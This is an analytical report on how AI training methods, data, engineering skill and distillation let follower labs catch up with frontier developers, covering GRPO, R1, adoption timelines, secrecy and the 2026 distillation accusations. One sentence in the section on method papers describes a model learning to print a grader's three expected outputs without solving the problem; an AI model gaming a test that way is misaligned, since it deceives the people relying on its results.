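In all of Cottier's cases, the developers published the architecture, the training process and the settings, so methods were not an important bottleneck. He estimates that knowing all the settings saves a copier about 8% of the total compute. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. He thinks publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped the most, more than donated compute or open-source training software.

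These numbers are mostly one researcher's estimates from a few cases, and some could be several times too high or too low. The cases also come from a period when AI labs published more openly. Cottier estimated a 70% chance that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would publish less in future, and all three have since published less.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and announced that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering. It said scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to reason. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training problems. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest.

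Keeping its method secret gave OpenAI a lead of only a few months. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and the finished model, R1, after four months, in January 2025. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced a model trained with similar methods on the same day as R1. Google had a reasoning model by December 2024, and Anthropic and xAI had theirs by February 2025.

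OpenAI's announcement had told its rivals that the approach worked and that more compute made it work better. DeepSeek also had a suitable algorithm already. It had published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. The model answers the same question several times, and software scores each answer. Every answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

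If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The usual earlier method also trained a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO doesn't need that model, which saves memory and computation.

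In the R1 paper, DeepSeek described training V3's base model by rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek also listed approaches that had failed, such as scoring each reasoning step separately, so others did not have to repeat them. It released the weights but not the training data or code.

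Small copies appeared within days. A group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle, using a 3-billion-parameter model, for about $30. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, started the Open R1 project to rebuild the missing data and code.

Matching DeepSeek's results took longer. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that plain GRPO had brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 30 points on AIME, while DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same starting model. Four changes raised their score to 50. One was to drop questions on which every answer gets the same score, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from them. A skilled team needed about two months to fill in what DeepSeek's paper had left out, on a model far smaller than R1. They published their fixes, with code and data, so the next team could skip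 that work.

Alibaba used GRPO to train the reasoning of its flagship Qwen3, which it released in April 2025, three months after R1.

### Adoption times

Technical reports are detailed enough to date the spread of a few other methods. For each, the table lists the first flagship model in which another developer said it had used the method. Latent attention is the compressed cache from DeepSeek-V2, and Muon is the optimizer that DeepSeek later adopted for V4. In DeepSeek's sparse attention, a small added component picks out the earlier tokens that matter, and the model ignores the rest. Linear attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size memory.

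| Method | First publication | First use in another developer's flagship | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024, DeepSeek | July 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 14 |
| GRPO | February 2024, DeepSeek | September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 7 |
| Muon | December 2024, Keller Jordan and others | July 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek sparse attention | September 2025, DeepSeek | February 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5 | 5 |
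| Linear attention | June 2020, academic researchers | January 2025, MiniMax-01 (dropped in October 2025) | 55 |

Every adopter in the table is Chinese, partly because of which labs publish what they use. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could have used any of these methods earlier without saying so.

Some accounts overstate how fast methods spread. Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), a translated report by Western analysts who visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies, says latent attention reached Kimi K2, GLM-5 and other models within about a year. It actually took 14 months to reach Kimi K2 and 21 months to reach GLM-5.

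The differences probably depend more on training schedules than on how hard the papers were to understand. Developers normally choose the type of attention before a model's main training run, so they had to wait for a new model to use latent attention, but they can add sparse attention to a trained model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes how engineers first trained only the component that selects tokens, for 1,000 steps, and then trained the whole model on another 20 billion tokens. Those 20 billion tokens are less than 0.1% of GLM-5's 28.5 trillion training tokens, and about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek had used for the same stage. The engineers report that the resulting model matched the original and cut attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

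Moonshot used Muon first in a small model, then in its flagship. It released the small model, Moonlight, in February 2025, two months after Jordan's description of Muon. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, Moonlight's design resembled DeepSeek-V3's, so it was also a trial of latent attention. The flagship followed five months later.

### Why a copy rarely works unchanged

Muon became unstable when Moonshot scaled it up. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report for Moonshot's model of the same name, describes a test on a mixture of experts with 53 billion parameters. Certain numbers inside the attention calculation grew past 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable and occasionally makes it fail. A standard remedy rescales the attention keys, but it doesn't work with latent attention because the model never fully reconstructs those keys. The engineers wrote a fix that shrinks the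 relevant parameters whenever the numbers pass a limit, and then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the error.

Zhipu combined the same two methods and found a different problem. When its engineers trained with Muon, latent attention scored lower than an older design, with 48.9 against 53.3 on a set of reasoning tasks and 33.5 against 38.5 on a coding test. Applying Muon separately to each part of the attention mechanism raised the scores to 51.8 and 36.7. The engineers also changed the shape of the attention layers, because DeepSeek had chosen the shape of V3's layers to suit the H800.

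Both companies solved these problems within a normal development cycle and published the solutions. A follower with weaker engineers might have concluded that the methods didn't work.

### Linear attention

Linear attention is attractive to anyone short of chips. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length, whereas with linear attention the work only doubles. Researchers published versions of linear attention in 2020, but MiniMax, a Chinese company, was unusual in building a flagship model around it in January 2025.

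MiniMax's next generation, M2, went back to full attention. MiniMax (2025) explained that efficient attention could not yet reliably beat full attention in a real product. The main reason, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, was that larger models with efficient attention did badly at connecting several clues scattered across a long document. A developer who tested the method only on small models could easily have missed this.

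Zhipu's experiments support the same conclusion. Its engineers converted half the attention layers of a 9-billion-parameter model to a recent form of linear attention and trained it on another 190 billion tokens. The model's score on a test with texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 75.3 to 64. A simplified version that reused more of the original parameters scored 67.

The method has since come back in a changed form. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, uses its own version of linear attention in three of every four attention layers, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The remaining layers keep latent attention. In hfviewer, a catalogue of more than 2,400 models, 29% of the models added in one recent quarter have linear-attention layers, up from almost none a year earlier. MiniMax has meanwhile turned to sparse attention for M3.

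Most published methods are never adopted. Several of the Chinese companies Huxiu describes adopt a change only if it raises efficiency by at least 20%. A table of adoption times leaves out the methods that weren't adopted, so it can't show what share of published methods is useful.

### What developers publish

The main shift toward secrecy in the United States came in March 2023, when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method from its report on the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety. It had published the size, data sources and training settings of GPT-3. Google described the 540-billion-parameter PaLM in detail in April 2022 but withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 a year later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.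 Anthropic has never published the size or training compute of its Claude models.

American companies still publish research on safety and on how models work internally, and OpenAI has released open-weight models such as gpt-oss-20b. They mainly withhold how they train their best models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, explains that companies have good reason to treat training know-how, infrastructure design and data composition as trade secrets, because each gives them an advantage. Meta was the main exception while it released its Llama models, though Luong mentions reports from 2025 that it might keep its next flagship model closed.

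Chinese companies, by contrast, have been releasing more open models. By Luong's count, based on Epoch AI's database, the total number of open Chinese models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total grew from 213 to 622. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. For most of these models, only the weights are open, and developers rarely publish the training data.

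For spreading methods, technical reports matter more than the number of models. According to the research notes *Kimi K3*, Moonshot released that model with a 47-page report and six code repositories, including the attention code and the software that distributes the experts over many chips. The weights come under a stricter licence than the code. Moonshot had published K3's form of linear attention in 2025, in a small experimental model, months before using it in its flagship, so a rival that acted on that paper at once need not have been behind.

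This openness may not last. One reason for it is a shortage of chips. Other companies can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, which lets Chinese developers benefit from computing capacity they don't own, according to an analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Another reason is government support, but Meinhardt and Nong (2025) warn in *Beyond DeepSeek* that it isn't guaranteed to continue. Huxiu describes ByteDance as the biggest exception to the open culture, though some ByteDance researchers publish. The company has far more money and computing power than most of its Chinese rivals, and if others become as rich, they may follow its example.

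### How ideas move without papers

People take methods with them when they change jobs. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes Chinese founders poaching each other's researchers, and the Western analysts whose report appeared on Huxiu found that know-how spreads between companies this way. Know-how can also cross borders. In December 2025 Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. Contracts and trade-secret law limit what such a researcher may pass on, but he still knows which approaches are worth trying.

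Anyone who downloads a model's released weights can also see how many layers and experts it has and what kind of attention it uses. They can learn much less about the data, the optimizer or the order of training, which is why Open R1 had to rebuild parts of the training process. Even without those details, a company can train the released model further and avoid the cost of the original run.

Often the most useful thing to learn about a method is that it works. Researchers had published mixture-of-experts models years before DeepSeek's V3, yet Meta still preferred a dense design in 2024. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how leading Chinese developers moved to mixture of experts almost unanimously within a year of DeepSeek's success. That success persuaded companies to risk an expensive training run on the design. A company can hardly keep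 it secret that a method works if it wants to sell the model.

### Would withholding papers slow a follower?

Keeping methods secret would probably slow followers for a while. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have needed about six more months to discover either (90% interval 1 to 18 months). He also estimates that DeepMind's Chinchilla rule cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of about three. A follower who never learned the rule would have needed more chips to make up the difference.

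By the lag formula, getting every method six months late would put a follower only two to four months further behind. That assumes secrecy works for every important method and the follower discovers none of them independently. The experience with o1 suggests that a well-resourced follower can often find a method on its own once it knows what to look for.

American secrecy would also have made little difference to the methods in the adoption table. Three of the five came from DeepSeek, and the other two from researchers outside the leading companies. Machine Heart's *How DeepSeek and Kimi’s Open‑Source Collaboration Is Redefining China’s AI Landscape* describes how DeepSeek and Moonshot now borrow from each other. Moonshot took latent attention from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek adopted Muon after Moonshot showed that it worked in a large model.

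This evidence is biased, though, because outsiders can't list the methods that companies have kept secret. The MIT study of 809 models found large differences in efficiency between companies, which suggests that some valuable knowledge stays private for a long time. Secrecy therefore seems most likely to work for details that rivals can't guess from a finished product, such as data recipes and the settings that keep a huge training run stable.

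For now, companies decide whether to publish their methods, because the US government has little power over papers. The export regulations that restrict chips exempt technology and software that their owners have published, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. A separate provision protects fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Other unpublished technology is not exempt, but sharing it requires a licence only if the rules control that technology. Officials could try to narrow the exemption, but a ban on publishing scientific papers would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

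Secrecy also has drawbacks for the country that practises it. Universities and smaller companies lose access to methods they could have tested and improved, and outside researchers find it harder to check a company's claims about its models. Openness has considerable political support, at least where model weights are concerned. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter in July 2026 urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely.

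Those who want to slow China's AI development mostly prioritize restricting chips. Anthropic, which supports strict export controls, calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. Cottier also recommended focusing on compute, with some effort on protecting methods. He suggested private talks among the top developers, and guessed that these had a 20% chance of keeping one insight as important as the Chinchilla rule unpublished each year. An agreement would work only if it included everyone who might make the same discovery. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained o1, but DeepSeek published its own method four months later.

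## What do data, engineering skill and stronger models' outputs add?

DeepSeek could release a rival to o1 within four months because it already had a strong base model, suitable training problems and engineers who had done similar work, none of which a developer gets just from reading the papers.

### What a method paper leaves out

Papers on training methods typically give the equations, the size of the model and the test results, but much less detail about the data. Before training, developers filter web pages, remove duplicates and decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. They also use models to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions or cleaner versions of existing pages. Few developers describe these steps in enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

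Reinforcement learning needs problems for the model to attempt and a grader, the software that scores each attempt. A grader for mathematics can compare the final answer with a known one, but longer tasks need a practice environment, such as a working copy of a shopping website. Mistakes in the grader harm training. For example, if it tests a program on only three inputs, the model can learn to print the three expected outputs without solving the problem.

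The settings in a paper suit the model, data and cluster used there, so a lab with a different setup has to tune them again. Wen's team showed in its optimizer tests how much difference tuning can make. Papers also rarely mention failed attempts, although DeepSeek's paper on R1 did.

Good researchers can work out many unpublished details themselves. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but at first described only the outline of its design. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on an accuracy measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

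### Is most algorithmic progress really better data?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data matters far more than the name "algorithmic progress" suggests. He thinks forecasters should treat it as a third source of progress, next to compute and algorithms. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, chosen to match what people want models to do and what benchmarks test.

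He also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which improved a lot at a fixed size and compute, and Scale AI and Surge AI, which each earn around $1 billion a year. As far as he can tell, most of that comes from preparing data for the big AI developers. None of this evidence separates the effect of data from that of other changes, and Millidge admits that his case rests on experience rather than detailed evidence. Qwen3 was also trained on far more tokens than Llama 2, so part of its advantage comes from compute.

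Epoch AI finds the argument for data plausible but isn't sure it fits the measured rate of progress, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or by distillation and still found very fast progress. Another possible explanation is training methods that bring larger gains at larger scale. However, Epoch AI observes that models improved over the year before its February 2026 essay although training compute grew little. This favours data, because scale-dependent methods can't easily explain it.

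The answer probably also depends on how progress is measured. The 2.7× yearly estimate is based on text prediction. Training on more exam questions helps a model pass exams, but may do little to help it predict the text of Wikipedia articles. Better data could therefore explain much of the progress on benchmarks but much less of the progress in text prediction.

### Experiments that vary the data

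Millidge proposed a simple test, training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a very similar experiment. The researchers took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newest was UltraFineWeb, a much larger web collection filtered by a trained classifier. The researchers trained combinations of recipe and data at budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

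At the largest budget, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipe by 3.7. Over six years, that is about 1.5× a year from data and 1.24× from the recipe. The two savings overlap, so changing both at once cut compute by a factor of 15, or about 1.57× a year, well short of the 44× that multiplying the two would give.

These models were tiny, trained with about a 300,000th of DeepSeek-V3's compute. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, but a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with repeated passes over a small, clean collection. The researchers also argue that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't detect. The benchmarks favour ordinary English prose, and The Pile, which includes code, patents and court opinions, scored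 worse than the older OpenWebText.

In a larger comparison in 2024, the open project DataComp-LM held the training recipe fixed and varied how it filtered the data. Its 7-billion-parameter model was trained with 6.6 times less compute than Meta's Llama 3 8B and did about as well on a broad set of language tests. The 6.6 figure compares models from two developers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data, but the DataComp-LM run used about 10,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in the other experiment.

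Other savings look bigger than they are. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) changed only the pre-training data of models that process images and text, and reached its results with up to about 150 times less training compute than some other models. Those models had gone through extensive post-training, so the comparison reflects much more than the difference in data. *UberWeb* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports equal accuracy with less compute in all 13 languages it covers, but the company has an obvious interest in the result.

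Models also leave much of their training data unused. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let models look up passages from their training data while answering questions. On the MMLU exam, this raised scores as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 4.86 on average, but by only 2.88 for the largest model. The method therefore helps developers with small models more than those with large ones, and each answer requires more computation.

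It is unclear whether careful curation raises the level a model can finally reach or only gets it there sooner. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) separates the two in theory, but its experiments stop at 1.1 billion parameters. Even getting there sooner would help a country that can't add chips. Curation also takes compute, though not a prohibitive amount. For the small reasoning model in *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), curation took 6,800 of about 45,400 GPU-hours, or 15%.

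If data explains most of the progress, this doesn't necessarily hurt a country that relies on publications. Every collection in the experiment on Patel's website was public, so anyone could have had the 12-fold saving by downloading the newest one. Companies keep the more expensive data private, such as problems written by doctors and mathematicians, practice environments and synthetic data. Producing these takes money and skilled people more than chips. China has both, but a smaller or poorer country would find it harder.

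### Keeping a large run alive

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that papers don't convey and people learn by doing the work. Nobody can measure it directly, but some of its effects show in how developers handle failures.

When Meta trained OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, and engineers replaced more than 100 machines. The model's error also shot up repeatedly, so they resumed training from an earlier saved version with smaller adjustments at each step. Google's engineers saw about 20 such jumps while training PaLM. They restarted from about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no trouble when used at another stage of training, so bad data alone didn't explain the jumps.

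By 2024 Meta had become much better at handling interruptions to training. It counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every three hours, and traced about 78% to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and the cluster still did useful work more than 90% of the time. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of V3.

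Newcomers can learn from these accounts because Meta and Google published them, but recognising which repair a failing run needs is harder than reading about one. Even in the small experiments described on Patel's website, the researchers' version of GPT-3 became unstable on one of the data collections, years after OpenAI had published the recipe.

### Getting more out of the same chips

Engineering skill also affects how much of a chip's theoretical speed a training run uses. Google's PaLM paper puts the figure at 21% for GPT-3, 33% for Gopher and 46% for PaLM. The three ran on different chips, so software doesn't account for the whole difference, but going from 21% to 46% has the same effect as having more than twice as many chips.

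This is one of the more valuable skills for a country with a fixed stock of chips, because it raises training compute. But a team that already reaches 40% utilization can gain at most another factor of 2.5, and in practice it will gain much less.

Moving to another type of chip means redoing much of this work. Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on the company's Ascend chips. Their first setup, with about 4,000 chips, reached 18.9% of the theoretical speed. After they reworked the software, about 6,000 chips ran at 30%, so each chip did about 1.6 times as much. Huawei designed the chips, so its engineers had help that outsiders would lack.

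The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips and couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training. If one of the world's best engineering teams can fail at this, a paper describing a method on Nvidia hardware is only a starting point for a country that has to use other chips.

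### Same papers, few frontier developers

Engineers in Paris, Seoul and Abu Dhabi can read the same papers as engineers in Beijing, but hardly any company outside the United States and China has come close to the frontier with a model it trained itself.

The French company Mistral is the most interesting case because American controls don't stop it from buying Nvidia's best chips. Its founders also had unusual experience. One had worked at DeepMind, and the other two had helped build the first Llama at Meta. In December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight mixture of experts that has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion per token. DeepSeek-V3 is nearly the same size, with 671 billion parameters and 37 billion used per token. By Mistral's own account, its model ranked sixth among open models on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

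So Mistral had the papers, good engineers and legal access to leading chips, but still wasn't at the frontier. It trained the model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3 but far fewer than the largest American clusters have. Mistral's case shows that being allowed to buy chips isn't enough if a company can't afford many of them. We can't tell much from it about whether skill or data held the company back.

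The United Arab Emirates is a better test of that. In 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s. By the usual rule, that took 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used. Falcon scored about 70 on MMLU, barely above Llama 2 70B, which had needed less than a quarter of the compute. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 fifteen months later. Some of V3's methods weren't available in 2023, so Llama 2, released only two months before Falcon, is the fairer comparison. It suggests that the institute's data, design choices or engineering made it use about four times as much compute as it needed for that score.

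Skilled people also tend to go where the money and the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and suspects that this gap is part of why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China has enough researchers to lose some, but most countries could lose their whole team if a few dozen people left.

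### How distillation saves compute

Another model's outputs can replace some of the missing data and some of the skill. In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Ordinary training and distillation then minimise different quantities:

ordinary loss = −log q(actual next token)

distillation loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

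Here q is the student's probability, p is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all tokens w. Suppose a text reads "the doctor picked up the" and continues with "phone". Ordinary training rewards only "phone". A teacher might give "phone" 40%, "chart" 25% and "scalpel" 10%, so the student learns about all three from one example. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. The 3% doesn't include the compute already used to train the teacher.

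Companies that sell access to a model usually provide only its written answers, so outside developers train on those. This still saves a lot of computation, because the answers already contain solutions that the new model would otherwise have to find by trial and error in reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning and training on examples written with R1 separately on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47 on AIME with reinforcement learning and 72.6 with the R1 examples. R1 itself scored 79.8. There were about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. One training pass over them takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations.

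However, Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the 32-billion-parameter version. The distillation used less than 1/4,000 as much compute as that earlier training. It also worked less well on smaller students, and in the same experiments the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9 on AIME. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for post-training, but the student still needs a good base model, and most of the compute goes into training that model.

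A published method remains available whatever its inventor does next, but distillation requires access to an existing stronger model. The owner can restrict that access, hide the model's reasoning or reserve its best model for selected customers. Open-weight models such as R1 are an exception, since nobody can take back weights that others have downloaded. Either way, the distilled model learns to imitate the stronger model's answers, but its developers don't learn how to build the stronger model's successor.

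### The accusations of 2026

For much of 2026, American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In the same post, Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, but objects to distillation that violates its terms.

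The claims then grew. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports another accusation. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

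The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory in September. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and puts the alleged total at billions of tokens since 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

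Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, head of its enterprise business, told China's National Business Daily that the improvement came from original changes to the architecture. When Nature published the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

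The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and accuses Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that the ministry has also claimed that many American companies distilled Chinese models. Developers outside China also use distillation. Elon Musk has said that his company used OpenAI's models in this way while developing Grok.

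Each side has an interest in its own account being believed. The American companies, whose records outsiders can't check, compete with the companies they accuse and want tighter controls. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Several researchers objected that he had published no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

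Some evidence doesn't depend on the accusers. The Russian outlet The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that Claude's outputs were in the training data, though some could have come from the open web. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and found that distillation from American models had become mainstream in Chinese industry. So Chinese developers almost certainly distil American models on a large scale, but this evidence doesn't show how much it helps them.

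### How much of the catch-up can distillation explain?

Kimi K3 is a poor example of a model copied from its rival Fable. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, points out in Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian news report, that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July. Moonshot released K3 about two weeks later, which was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who criticized K3, conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance. Outputs from earlier Claude models may still have helped.

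*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the American agencies claimed distillation had let DeepSeek understate the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, which it put at $5.6 million. But that figure is based on the reported GPU-hours, which are consistent with the model's size and number of training tokens. Distillation can't explain why V3 needed so few operations per token, though it could partly explain why the model was so good for its compute if the data contained many answers from stronger models.

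The alleged amounts of data are large for post-training but small for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. That is 25 times as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1. The advisory describes billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, which implies closer to 1,000 tokens each. At 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per exchange, 200 million exchanges would total 0.2 to 2 trillion tokens, shared among several companies, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion.

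Kyle Chan of Brookings draws the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects measures against distillation to slow updates to existing models, and he expects limits on computing power to slow the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks distillation is becoming less important because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning.

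Epoch AI estimated that the benefit of distillation depends heavily on the test. Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on a set of science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on mathematics. The evidence is weaker across a broader range of tests. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

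In the earlier example, where methods improve 3-fold a year and the leader's compute grows 5-fold, a tenfold deficit means a lag of about 10 months. If distillation is worth a factor of 3, the lag falls to log(10/3) / log(15) ≈ 0.44 years, or about 5 months. Distillation could therefore cut the lag by about half, though the factor of 3 is only one reading of "several". It can't eliminate the lag, because the follower has to wait for the leader to release a model, then collect its answers and train on them. The benefit also lasts only while the follower has access to the leader's models. People familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that better safeguards had already slowed both companies, and that Moonshot had started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

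## What is a large cluster needed for besides the final training run?

The 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 cover only the run that produced the released model. Published methods and training on another model's answers can reduce the GPU-hours needed for that run, but developers also need chips for trial runs, synthetic data, testing and serving users.

Trial runs show how a design will behave before a company commits months of computing to it. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, started training a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the engineers first trained four smaller models, using about 1% of the compute planned for the final run. These trials revealed a sign of instability, and the engineers fixed the problem before starting the final run. The 1% figure excludes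 the preceding year of work. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) lists two earlier series of models that each went up to 10²³ operations.

Evaluation has come to need more compute as benchmarks have moved from exam questions to long tasks, though companies don't publish what share of their compute it uses. Research now also uses AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding-agent work a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. List prices overstate what the work costs OpenAI.

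All of this competes with the final run for the same chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them. He thought using so many on one run for months would have been "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed them for experiments and its users.

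### Research spending and final runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For OpenAI, the figures came from press reports. Denain and Wu estimated what the final runs cost, mostly with this formula:

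cost = training compute / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is measured in operations per second. They assumed a utilization of 15 to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each period's spending with the models released a quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development months before its release.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
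|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

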